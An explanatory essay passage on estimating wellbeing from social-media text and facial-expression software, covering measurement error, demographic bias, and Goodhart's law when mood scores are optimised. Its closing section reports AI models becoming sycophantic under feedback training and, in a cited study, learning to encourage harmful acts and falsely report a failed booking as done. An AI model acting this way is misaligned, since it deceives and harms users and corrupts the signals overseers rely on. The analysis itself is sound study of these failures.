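Comparing places is much harder. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million Gallup survey answers across 1,208 American counties. Counties whose tweets contained more of LIWC's positive words tended to have lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.21. LabMT, another popular word list, did even worse, with a correlation of −0.27.

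A few common words caused much of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words that LIWC counted, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties. "Lol" can signal irony, flirtation or sympathy as well as amusement. Removing these three words changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13, which has the right sign but is still too weak to be much use. Some supposedly negative words, such as "frustrating" and "embarrassing", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more.

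Trained models did better, and the best, which learned directly from other counties' survey results, reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. However, part of this success came from detecting prosperity. Mentions of "taxes" and "mortgages" predict higher wellbeing because people who mention them tend to have incomes and houses. When the researchers controlled for income and education, most of the associations shrank considerably. A model like this can correctly identify the happier county without detecting any feeling in the posts.

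Comparisons between countries have also given weak results. Iacus, Porro and Qi (2026), in *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being*, extended the American index to other countries and compared it with the World Values Survey. They combined the ratings of happiness, life satisfaction, inner peace, depression and anxiety into a single measure. These ratings agreed closely with each other, but across 30 countries the combined measure correlated with its survey counterpart at only 0.25. The true figure could plausibly be zero. For religion the correlation was 0.58, which the researchers think is higher because the religious questions match the tweets more closely. Another likely reason is that countries differ so much in religiosity that even a crude measure can rank them roughly.

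Counting emotion words is a very poor way to measure how an individual feels. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, asked young adults repeatedly during the day how they felt in four studies. Neither their answers nor the emotion words in their Facebook posts predicted the other. When the team simulated much larger samples, statistically significant relationships appeared, but in three of six models they ran in the wrong direction. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) reports correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users.

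The posts did contain information about feelings, however. When Kross and colleagues had people read the posts and judge how emotional they were, the judgements consistently predicted how the writers felt. *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier* (Warren, 2019) describes a similar result for speech. Jessie Sun and colleagues had 185 American students wear audio recorders for a week. The students' emotion words were unrelated to their reported mood, but the impressions of research assistants who listened to the recordings matched it, perhaps because the assistants could hear tone of voice.

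Language models that read a whole post might match human judgements more closely than word lists do. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness* (2026) cites studies in which people's language accurately predicted their wellbeing. Those studies concern lasting differences between people, which are easier to detect than short-term changes in a person's mood. Even so, the trained models that Jaidka and colleagues tested on 2,321 Facebook users all had correlations below 0.25.

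Results for life satisfaction are mixed. Facebook once published a "Gross National Happiness" index based on positive and negative words in status updates. The index looked plausible because it rose on national holidays and followed a weekly cycle. For *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?* (2014), Wang, Kosinski and colleagues gave a life satisfaction questionnaire to an average of 34 Facebook users a day for a year. The correlation between the users' scores and the index was negative but not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the index measured neither wellbeing nor mood.

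The conclusion about mood goes too far, because the questionnaire had no questions about mood. The test was also weak. The average of 34 people's answers will fluctuate by about a sixth of the typical spread between individuals even if nobody's satisfaction changes, and a nation's satisfaction probably changes less than that from one day to the next. Metzler and colleagues used larger weekly surveys in Britain and found correlations of 0.38 and 0.56 between tweets and life satisfaction in two successive periods. These correlations are respectable, but the pandemic was affecting both mood and life satisfaction at the time.

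### Why the same score can succeed and fail

A simple model explains most of this pattern. Suppose that a place's score on a given day is

*M* = *a* + *kF* + *e*,

where *F* is the average felt affect of the people there and *k* is how strongly it shows in their posts. The term *a* stands for their habits of expression, such as how often they write "lol", and *e* is random error, which shrinks as the number of posts grows.

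If the same kinds of people post in the same way on two days, subtracting one day's score from the other cancels *a* and leaves the change in feeling plus a small error. *a* does not cancel when we compare two counties. Suppose people in one county feel better, which adds 0.02 to its score, while people in the other write "lol" more often, which adds 0.05. The less happy county will score 0.03 higher, however many posts we collect.

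A score can be nearly useless for each person and still work for the group, because the main difficulty with individuals is *e*, which shrinks when many independent posts are averaged. Suppose bad news lowers everyone's score by 0.02, but a typical post varies by about 0.5 for unrelated reasons. Nobody could detect the effect in one person's posts. In the average of 10,000 independent posts, the random error falls to 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005, so the effect is four times as large as the error.

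The correlation between the score and real mood also depends on how much real mood varies. If real mood varies by three units and the error by two, the correlation is 3/√(3² + 2²), or 0.83. If mood later varies by only one unit and the method stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.45. This probably partly explains why the correlations for fear in Britain fell so far after the first months of the pandemic. It also makes the score less reliable in quiet periods. Life satisfaction is even harder to track because it changes slowly, over years in which a platform's users and the way they express themselves also change.

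### Who and what is in the sample

People who post are not a random sample of the public. In a representative Austrian survey used by Pellert and colleagues, about 18% of respondents had a Twitter account and 7% had an account with Der Standard, and these users were more often young, male and highly educated. Correcting for such differences may help less than expected. When Jaidka and colleagues reweighted their data by age, gender, income and education, the correlations changed by less than 0.10, and the same word lists still gave misleading results.

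One reason may be that people of the same age and income still differ in what they share. *Once more with feeling*, a study of millions of Facebook posts, found that people with larger and more varied networks of friends share fewer emotions. The study also found that far more women than men used Facebook's tool for tagging a post with a feeling. Iacus and colleagues therefore describe their index as measuring people's tendency to express wellbeing, not how common wellbeing is. A stronger language model would misread fewer posts, but it still could not detect feelings that people left out of their posts.

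Dialect and language cause errors that differ between groups. In the Austrian forum, use of LIWC's negative words had no relationship with reported mood (*r* = 0.03), although the same list worked on Austrian tweets. Forum users wrote more in dialect, which has no standard spelling, and Pellert and colleagues suspect that they used it especially to swear and complain. If so, the list missed much of what people were unhappy about. Language models cope better with unusual spelling, but the Llama model behind the flourishing index officially supports only eight languages. Its developers' tests suggest that training on the task carries over to other languages, but Iacus and colleagues warn in their international comparison that errors may differ between languages and countries, which could make one nation look gloomier than another.

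Some posts come from bots. Researchers remove many bots by excluding accounts with very few followers. Garcia and colleagues collected their tweets in July 2021 and got only those still online, so Twitter's own deletions had also removed many of the bots active during the previous two years. A system that scores posts as they appear would include posts from bots that the platform has not yet deleted.

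Text written by language models is a newer problem, and most of the validation data predate it. The American counties study ends in 2015, the Austrian survey took place in 2020, and the British comparisons end in 2021. The archive behind the flourishing index stops in July 2023, when Twitter ended academic access to its data, only about seven months after ChatGPT's release.

Machine-written posts can raise a population's measured sentiment even if no person feels or writes any differently. Suppose people's posts have an average sentiment score of 0.1 and machine-written posts, which are more cheerful, average 0.6. If machines write 10% of posts, the overall score is 0.15. If their share rises to 20%, the score rises to 0.20. This is a *composition effect*, a change in an average that comes from a change in the mix of things being averaged. Filtering out bots would not fully solve the problem,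 because people also use language models to write posts under their own names, and the tone of those posts may depend more on the model than on the person's mood.

All these studies also tested scores that nobody was trying to raise. The platforms' algorithms influenced what people saw and wrote, but the researchers only observed, and the large swings in mood came mostly from a pandemic. When a virus frightens people, *F* changes and the posts change with it. An operator can raise *M* by changing *F*, but also by changing *a*, for instance by showing people more posts that invite a "lol" in reply. We cannot tell from the Austrian forum's correlation of 0.93 which of the two an operator has changed.

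## How well do cameras read emotion from faces?

Software is good at recognising an obvious expression in a clear picture. It is much worse at telling what the person feels, because people often smile without being happy and are often happy without smiling. Cameras have one advantage over social media because they also capture people who never post. Averaging the cameras' readings over a crowd removes much of the error, but not errors that affect many faces in the same way.

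### From a face to a label

The software first finds each face in the image and, in a video, follows it from frame to frame. Many programs then describe the face's movements with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. FACS divides facial movement into numbered action units, each corresponding to a muscle or group of muscles. For example, action unit 4 lowers the brows, and action unit 12 raises the corners of the lips.

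FACS describes only movement, so a program needs further rules to infer emotions from action units. Raised inner brows, lowered brows and lowered lip corners typically count together as sadness, according to *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships*. Version 8 of FaceReader, a widely used commercial program, detects 20 of the 46 action units and uses them to estimate six emotions and a neutral state.

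Detecting facial movements is easier than inferring emotion from them. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs matched expert human coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 competition using everyday pictures, accuracy was below 83%. Newer programs have probably improved on this, but conditions on a street at night are still much worse than in a laboratory.

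Other systems learn emotion labels directly from pictures. One network used in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) learned from 247,292 YouTube clips of faces. English speakers in India had ticked the emotions they saw in each clip, and the network learned to predict what proportion of raters would tick each one. An operator can also send a general-purpose AI model a photograph and a list of emotions and ask it to choose. All these methods depend on somebody's judgement of what a face shows.

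Cameras that read the pulse instead, as Tiandy's police camera does, have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues found no reliable link between any emotion and a particular set of bodily changes, even in analyses that pooled hundreds of experiments. When people are angry, for instance, their skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same.

### What the accuracy figures measure

FaceReader matched the labels on 88% of the photographs in two standard collections, while people matched 85%, according to *Overconfident, but angry at least*. Collections like these consist mostly of posed expressions, in which someone makes a face on request. The program can correctly label a pose as angry even if the person posing felt no anger, so its slightly higher score doesn't show that it reads emotions better than people do.

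Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have often confused agreement about how a face looks with accuracy about what the person feels. Four sources of mostly posed photographs supplied the images for two-thirds of the studies of face perception that psychologists and neuroscientists published between 2000 and 2020. Researchers can use such photographs to test whether observers agree about a face, but to test whether the observers are right, they also need to know what the person was feeling, which most collections don't include.

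Agreement with the labels is lower when pictures are less carefully posed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 20 AI models on about 11,000 faces from four collections. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 62% of the labels. It scored 82% for happiness, 49% for anger, 43% for fear and only 9% for contempt. GPT-5 matched 23% overall, mainly because it tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry.

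Part of the shortfall comes from the labels. On AffectNet, the hardest of the four collections for most of the models, no model matched more than 51% of the labels. But *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) notes that human annotators agree with each other only about 60% of the time. A model that disagrees with a label is therefore not necessarily wrong.

Newer models can use video, sound and the surrounding scene. In *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered 70% of questions about the emotion expressed in a single video. On questions about pairs of videos, the best model scored only 55%. The lower score is a concern for optimising a crowd's mood, because an optimiser has to compare the crowd before and after a change.

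Context affects how people read faces. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, people judged a photographed face differently when they also read the scenario the actor was portraying. A model that analyses the whole scene should therefore agree more closely with human observers, but it could still be wrong about what the person feels. If the grieving woman were smiling beside a birthday cake, the cake would increase the model's confidence that she was happy.

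*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026), a study of speech, compared speakers' ratings of their own feelings with other people's ratings of the recordings. Each speaker talked for about two minutes. Agreement was 0.30 on how positive the speakers felt and about zero on how excited they felt, using a statistic similar to a correlation that also penalises differences in level.

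Software trained on observers' labels had the same weakness. One language model's estimates of how positive the speakers felt agreed with observers at 0.64, but with the speakers themselves at only 0.31. Matching the observers more closely would not have closed that gap, because the observers had misjudged the speakers too.

The software did much better when people talked about something that mattered to them. The researchers had one AI model, gpt-oss-20B, rate how personally significant each recording was to the speaker and estimate how positive the speaker felt. Its estimates agreed with the speakers at 0.8 for the recordings it rated most significant and at nearly zero for the least significant. If the same is true of faces, cameras might read emotion reasonably well at a funeral or a cup final and badly in everyday life. Researchers are starting to collect the data to test this. *Smile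 on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes* (2025) describes a dataset that records what participants said they felt separately from what experts saw in their faces, and adds measurements of their eyes.

### The dispute over facial expression

Ekman and his followers hold that each of a few basic emotions has a typical facial expression, which evolved to signal it and is the same everywhere. They accept that people sometimes hide these expressions out of habit or to follow *display rules*, which are social norms about what to show. For example, an angry employee may smile at their boss.

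Barrett and colleagues doubt that each emotion has one standard signal that a person could hide. An angry person may scowl, laugh or go quiet, depending on their goal, and the researchers regard this variety as part of how emotion works. They argue that inferring anger from a scowl requires evidence of both reliability, meaning that angry people usually scowl, and specificity, meaning that people seldom scowl when they are not angry.

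There is weak evidence that people reliably make the predicted face when they feel an emotion. Across 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made that face in an average of 22% of emotional episodes. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.31. Few studies had measured whether each expression occurs only with its predicted emotion.

Individual experiments can be more striking. In one study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters gave a full smile, the kind that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment in which people watched the axe scene from *The Shining*. None of the eleven who said they felt surprise showed the standard surprised face. In another experiment, both a delightful task and a frustrating one made people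 smile.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, reached similar figures. The predicted expression accompanied the emotion at an average rate of 0.13 when they counted only complete expressions, and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression had a correlation of 0.30. These figures don't independently confirm the earlier review, because Barrett and colleagues took their averages from previous versions of the same analysis.

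A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), accepts the numbers but draws the opposite conclusion, noting that the association is about one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols's main analyses excluded studies of amusement and studies that followed the same person over time, and argues that including them would have made the association larger.

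The objection about following the same person has some support. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* compared tennis players with themselves from point to point. The strength of their feelings correlated with the strength of their expressions at 0.58 for positive feelings after winning a point and 0.64 for negative feelings after losing one. Comparing people with themselves removes the difference between naturally lively and naturally impassive faces. Competitive tennis also produces strong feelings that players have little reason to hide.

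Measurement error is another reason to think 0.30 is too low. Suppose self-reports of emotion have a reliability of 0.6 and the coding of faces 0.8, where 1 means no random error. The true correlation would then be 0.30/√(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.43. The sceptics' deeper worry is that no objective test can measure what someone feels. Every study must rely on people's own reports or someone else's guess, and the formula corrects only for random errors in those.

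Both sides can be right, because an association can be large by the standards of psychology and still be a poor basis for judging one person. Suppose 30% of angry people scowl, and 10% of everyone else scowls because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes. If 50 of the 1,000 people on a street are angry, 15 people will scowl from anger and 95 for other reasons. Scowling is three times as common among angry people, but if software labels every scowl as anger, 86% of those labels will be wrong.

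The two sides also disagree about how universal expressions are. Ekman's tradition relies largely on studies in which people match faces to emotions. Penn State's *Anger*, a textbook chapter, reports a 1989 study in which 87% of American and 70% of Japanese participants identified anger correctly. It also describes a later study by Carlos Crivelli and colleagues, in which 91% of Spanish participants chose the scowling face as the angry one. Only 7% of participants from the Trobriand Islands in Papua New Guinea did so, while 30% chose a gasping face that Westerners associate with fear.

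The most ambitious evidence that facial expressions are universal comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that each of 16 expressions tended to appear in particular contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and that these associations were 70% the same across 12 world regions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that facial expressions are mostly local conventions.

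But nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. A smile at a wedding may express joy, politeness or an awareness of the camera, and all three could be common at weddings everywhere. According to ZME Science, the network had learned its 16 expressions from English speakers in India, so it may have missed expressions they would not have recognised. The study supports the claim that faces carry similar social information around the world, but it doesn't show how often a camera would be right about someone's feelings.

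### Whose faces do cameras misread?

In her 2018 paper *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Lauren Rhue tested two commercial services on photographs of professional basketball players. On average, Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service rated them as three times as contemptuous, as she explained in The Conversation. When she compared players who were smiling to the same degree, Face++ still rated the Black players as angrier. With Microsoft's service, the difference disappeared as the smiles widened.

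Rhue did not know how the players felt. But Face++ rated one smiling Black player, Collison, almost as angry as happy, even though it had recognised his smile. It is hard to see what in his expression could justify the anger rating. These results come from 2018 software and don't measure how large the difference is in current models, but they show that a system can detect a facial movement correctly and still attach a biased emotional label to it.

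Culture can cause an even larger error. In Cowen and colleagues' 2024 study, people watched short videos while webcams recorded their faces, and reported how they felt. A model fitted to American faces and feelings made predictions that had almost no correlation with average feelings in Japan (0.01), while a model fitted to Japanese data reached 0.80.

Most of the problem came from differences in how intensely people expressed emotion. Expressions of amusement, joy and disgust were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. When the researchers rescaled expressions to the normal range for each country, the American model's correlation in Japan rose from 0.01 to 0.67. This is encouraging, although only 61 people took part in Japan, and the lead author works for Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software. Rescaling would also be harder on a street than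 in a study, because the software would need the right norm for each passer-by, and inferring that from someone's appearance would introduce new errors.

Good error rates by age, disability and neurotype are harder to find, but there are reasons to expect problems. Barrett and colleagues note that of 19 expressions researchers proposed for negative emotion in infants, only three had the same form as in adults. Dawel and colleagues describe a neurological condition in which people can smile deliberately but don't smile when something pleases them, so a camera would detect their polite smiles but miss their pleasure. The same paper lists autism and blindness among the conditions in which researchers have studied how people produce expressions. A system trained on sighted, non-autistic adults may mistake any such difference in expression for a difference in mood.

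Deaf signers present another difficulty because sign languages use the face for grammar as well as feeling, such as raising the eyebrows to mark a question. *Emotion Recognition in Signers* (2025) describes an attempt to build suitable data, but for one set of 1,438 clips, two annotators chose the emotion from the written subtitles. Their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and neither could have known from a subtitle what the signer felt.

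### Does averaging over a crowd help?

Averaging across many faces greatly reduces the effect of differences between individuals. In Cowen and colleagues' study, the correlation between one person's facial expression and the average feeling a video produced in that person's country was only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. For the average expression of a very large audience, the researchers estimated correlations of 0.70 and 0.80.

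Their method also shows how large a crowd needs to be. If one face captures a share *s* of the variation in the whole audience's average expression, then the average of *N* faces captures

*Ns* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*s*).

The study estimated *s* at 14.5% for American participants and 3.1% for Japanese participants. Ten faces would therefore capture 63% in America and 24% in Japan, and a hundred would capture 94% and 76% respectively.

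These results are the most encouraging for anyone who wants to measure a crowd's mood by camera, but the conditions were very favourable. The researchers told participants to use their faces expressively. The videos ranged from newborn babies to decaying carcasses, so average feelings varied far more between videos than they would between two ordinary evenings on the same street. The model was also trained on participants' own reports of their feelings, whereas most commercial software is trained on observers' labels.

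Averaging does not remove errors that point in the same direction. Suppose that a system reads mood on a scale from 0 to 10, and person *i*'s reading is

*mᵢ* = *Fᵢ* + *bᵢ* + *eᵢ*,

where *Fᵢ* is what they feel, *bᵢ* is a consistent error in how the system reads people like them, and *eᵢ* is random error. If the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, its effect on the average of 10,000 independent readings is 2/√10,000, or 0.02 points. Now suppose that the system reads a fifth of the people 1 point too low. The average will be 0.2 points too low, whether the crowd contains a hundred people or a million.

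A consistent error of 1 point is hard to notice in a single reading that is typically off by 2 points at random. If the random errors are independent, averaging 10,000 readings shrinks them to about 0.02 points, but the consistent error stays at 1 point.

A consistent error does little harm if the operator compares a crowd only with itself, because it cancels out as long as the mix of people stays the same. If the people whom the system misreads grow from a fifth of the crowd to three-tenths, the average falls by another 0.1 points even though nobody feels any worse. If that original fifth stops coming, the average rises by 0.2. On a street with many tourists, or with students one night and pensioners the next, such changes could easily be larger than the effect of new lighting.

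Some errors affect everyone at once. On the street where 110 people in 1,000 were scowling, 15 of them from anger, the camera would count 120 scowls if the number of angry people doubled to 100. It would also count about 120 if the sun came out and the share of people scowling for other reasons rose from 10% to 11%, so the count can't be used to distinguish a doubling of anger from a change in the weather. Company has a similar effect, since the judo winners smiled only when they were interacting with someone. Smiles may become more common because more people are out with friends, even if no one is happier.

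Software can also distort the average by recognising some emotions better than others. Suppose it recognises 80% of happy faces and 50% of angry ones, and labels the rest neutral. A crowd with 1,000 of each will appear to contain 800 happy people and 500 angry ones. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* found a similar imbalance when three AI models read body movements. The models recognised 64% to 85% of positive gestures but only 51% to 59% of negative ones, while people recognised about 76% of both.

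An operator could estimate these errors by asking a random sample of people on the street how they feel and comparing their answers with the camera's readings. But the survey would already provide much of the information the camera was meant to collect. If answers also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 400 honest answers has a typical error of 2/√400, or 0.1 points, half the camera's error with 10,000 faces. People who refuse to answer, or who answer politely rather than honestly, would bias the survey too. The camera's main advantage is that it can take readings all night, which makes it better suited to detecting sudden changes than to measuring how happy people are.

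## Why does optimising the measure pull it away from wellbeing?

A mood score can rise without anyone feeling better. People may show more cheerfulness than they feel, the software may misread them, or the system may stop counting some unhappy people. An optimiser receives only the score, so it favours whatever raises the score most easily, which is seldom improving people's lives.

### Four ways to raise a score

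Suppose a system counts *n* people. For each person *i*, let *Wᵢ* be how well they really feel on a scale from 0 to 10, *xᵢ* the difference between what they show and what they feel, and *eᵢ* the error the sensor makes in reading what they show. The score is

*M* = (1/*n*) Σ (*Wᵢ* + *xᵢ* + *eᵢ*),

where Σ means adding up over the people the system counts. The operator presumably cares about the average of *W* over everybody. But the optimiser can raise *M* through *W*, *x* or *e*, or by changing which people it counts.

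In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 700 have a wellbeing of 7 out of 10 and 300 have a wellbeing of 3. Everyone posts honestly and the software reads every post correctly, so the measured average and the true average are both 5.8. A platform then starts showing gloomy posts to fewer people. Half of the unhappy residents get no replies and stop posting. The other 150 notice that cheerful posts reach more people and begin to post as if their wellbeing were 5. All 300 have lost a place to talk about their troubles, which lowers each person's wellbeing by half a point.

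The score now covers 850 people:

*M* = (700 × 7 + 150 × 5) / 850 = 6.65.

The true average still covers all 1,000:

(700 × 7 + 300 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 5.65.

The score has risen by 0.85, although nobody in the town feels better than before and the true average has fallen by 0.15. Taking the changes in order, the loss of wellbeing lowers the score by 0.15, the departure of 150 people raises it by 0.56, and the cheerful posting raises it by another 0.44. (A different order would split the gains differently but give the same total.) The departures are a composition effect, because they change the average without changing any person in it. Better emotion recognition would not have helped, since the software read every post correctly.

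The score doesn't reflect the harm at all, because half of the people harmed don't post and the rest post as if they felt 5. If they had each lost two points instead of half a point, the score would still be 6.65.

Getting the same rise honestly would require lifting all 300 unhappy people from 3 to about 5.8, which might mean finding them work, treating their depression or getting them out of bad housing. Changing a ranking rule is much easier and takes an afternoon. Nobody has to intend the deception, because a program that tries many ranking rules and keeps the one with the highest score will choose this one if it is among the candidates and no other scores as high.

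### The kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone relies on it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out that the law is now applied to so many failures that its meaning is vague. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

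*Regressional* Goodhart happens because a high reading is usually partly luck. Suppose a city tries 100 lighting patterns for one night each. The patterns' true effects on mood have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the errors in the nightly readings have a standard deviation of 0.2. The pattern with the highest reading will typically look about 0.56 points better than average, but its true advantage will be only about 0.11. Any inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the problems of building reasoning systems that are part of the world they act on, says this kind of Goodhart appears to be the easiest to beat, because an operator who knows roughly how large the errors are can discount high readings accordingly.

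That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the problem stays very weak. But if the discrepancy occasionally takes enormous values, and is more prone to them than the goal is, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a worse outcome. Mood data could easily contain such errors. A network of bots might flood a town with cheerful posts on a few days a year, and an operator would probably choose those days to learn from.

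In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the relationship it relied on no longer holds. Sometimes the operator's model was too simple. A platform may find that users who see ten jokes a day are slightly happier than users who see five, assume the trend continues, and show everybody two hundred. In other cases the model was right for ordinary conditions, but different causes take over outside them. More smiling on a street probably goes with better moods on most evenings, but if nearly everyone has been smiling for three hours, the cause may be alcohol.

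*Causal* Goodhart arises when the operator's action breaks the link between the score and the goal. Feelings affect words, and words affect the score, so a phone keyboard that suggests cheerful words raises the score without changing the feelings. An operator can also raise the score directly, by lowering the threshold at which software labels a face happy. Acting on something that affects both the score and the goal is less harmful. Being out with friends improves people's moods and makes them smile more, so a city that paid for street parties might raise both. But once everybody was at a party, the remaining differences in smiling would be a weaker sign of who was happy, and the score would be a poorer guide to what to do next.

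*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in training chatbots. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length. Optimising for the score then makes answers longer but no better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. Suppose an advertiser discovers that a feed promotes cheerful posts and writes its advertisements in a cheerful tone. The feed will then promote the advertisements too. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it.

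Incentives can also backfire. In one story, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. (Manheim and Garrabrant call the event "supposed", and it may not have happened.) If a city paid bar owners a bonus for a high mood score, they might turn away anyone who looked miserable. People can also game a measure without a bonus, as the fifteen friends did when they rigged Stafford Beer's dials.

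Several of these mechanisms contributed to the town's score of 6.65. The platform's ranking rule changed how people's words related to their feelings, and people who wanted an audience adapted to it. The rule also removed the unhappiest people from the data, so the remaining posts came from a different population than the one used to test the score.

### How a government could cheat, and how software could

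Governments have long had reasons to improve their statistics rather than the conditions they measure. In *Political economy of happiness*, Frey and Gallus (2013) ask what would happen if a government made a national happiness index, compiled from surveys, its main goal. They would welcome some responses, such as reducing unemployment, which lowers the life satisfaction even of people who still have jobs, improving schools, curbing inflation and ending subsidies for long commutes. But these measures are slow and expensive, and an election may be close. They therefore also list ways to raise the index without improving anything, most of which have an automated counterpart.

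| What a government could do | What an automated system could do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence through the media how people think things are going | Show users more good news and less bad news | What people express, and perhaps what they feel |
| Ask about happiness before politics, or run the survey on Valentine's Day | Take readings on Friday evenings and at festivals | The moments that count |
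| Leave out prisoners, immigrants and mentally ill people, and include visitors | Exclude low-scoring accounts or streets as unrepresentative | The people who count |
| Send reminders only to non-respondents who are probably happy | Send "share your day" prompts only to cheerful users | The people who count |
| Drop very low answers as outliers | Label very gloomy posts as spam | The people who count |
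| Adopt a more favourable index | Switch to a model that gives higher scores | Sensor error |
| Hand out a pill that makes people happy | Supply whatever gives each user the most immediate pleasure | What people feel, though not necessarily how their lives go |
| Delete unhappy answers and invent happy ones | Delete gloomy posts and generate cheerful ones | The people who count, and whether they are people |

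The formula for *M* simplified wellbeing by treating it as a feeling, so a pill that worked would really raise *W*. A hedonist might accept that as an improvement, as long as it lasted, but someone who thinks a good life requires friendship or achievement would not. Frey and Gallus think the idea of such a pill is less outlandish than it sounds, because so many people already take coffee, alcohol or Ritalin.

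They argue that politicians would be more tempted to falsify a happiness index than other statistics, because voters would be watching one number instead of many and nobody can check subjective answers against prices or quantities. Their evidence comes from economic figures. Argentina reported inflation of 9.7% when *The Economist* put the true rate close to 24%, and the European Commission said that Greece had deliberately misreported its public finances. They report no case of a government faking a happiness index, and voters would probably never judge a government by one number. But the examples show that governments falsify even figures that outsiders can check, so some would probably falsify a happiness index too.

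Survey respondents also have incentives to misreport their happiness. In a companion paper, *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013), Frey and Gallus describe a left-wing voter under a right-wing government who understates her happiness to punish it, while a right-wing neighbour overstates his. Lying has almost no consequences for either of them. Whether the two effects cancel out depends on how many people do each and by how much, so an analyst could not correct for them without knowing everyone's motives. Frey and Gallus warn that a government might claim its citizens had become happier when they were miserable.

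Automation changes the risk in two ways. A minister who wants to drop the unhappy answers needs statisticians to do it, and one of them may tell a newspaper. But if engineers tune a spam filter by choosing the version that gives the best mood score, the filter may come to remove gloomy posts without anybody having decided that it should. On the other hand, software can use only the controls that its operators give it. A program that can only adjust street lamps can't exclude anyone from the data or switch to a different model, so the middle column of the table mostly lists permissions that operators should withhold.

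### AI that learns from human approval

Chatbots are the best-documented case of software optimising people's reactions. Many developers train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. Some developers also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. A rating records how a user felt about an answer, and the developer uses it as a proxy for the answer's quality.

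Users often like to hear that they are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to endorse false beliefs that users reveal in their prompts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

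The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, so it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to release the update. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day the company began restoring the previous version.

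OpenAI conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The evidence for this explanation is limited, because the update combined several changes, the company called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it published no figures for how much each change contributed. The episode is still a good example of a measure rising while what it was meant to track got worse, in a product that hundreds of millions of people used. It also shows that users can approve of an answer that worsens their mood, for example by giving a thumbs-up to one that makes them angrier.

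A controlled experiment had already produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had been through safety training and behaved well almost all the time. They had it talk to users simulated by language models, and repeatedly trained it on the conversations these users rated best and worst.

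In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rated it highly if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed out of their sight. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would have been satisfied with that answer until they got to the airport and found they had no ticket.

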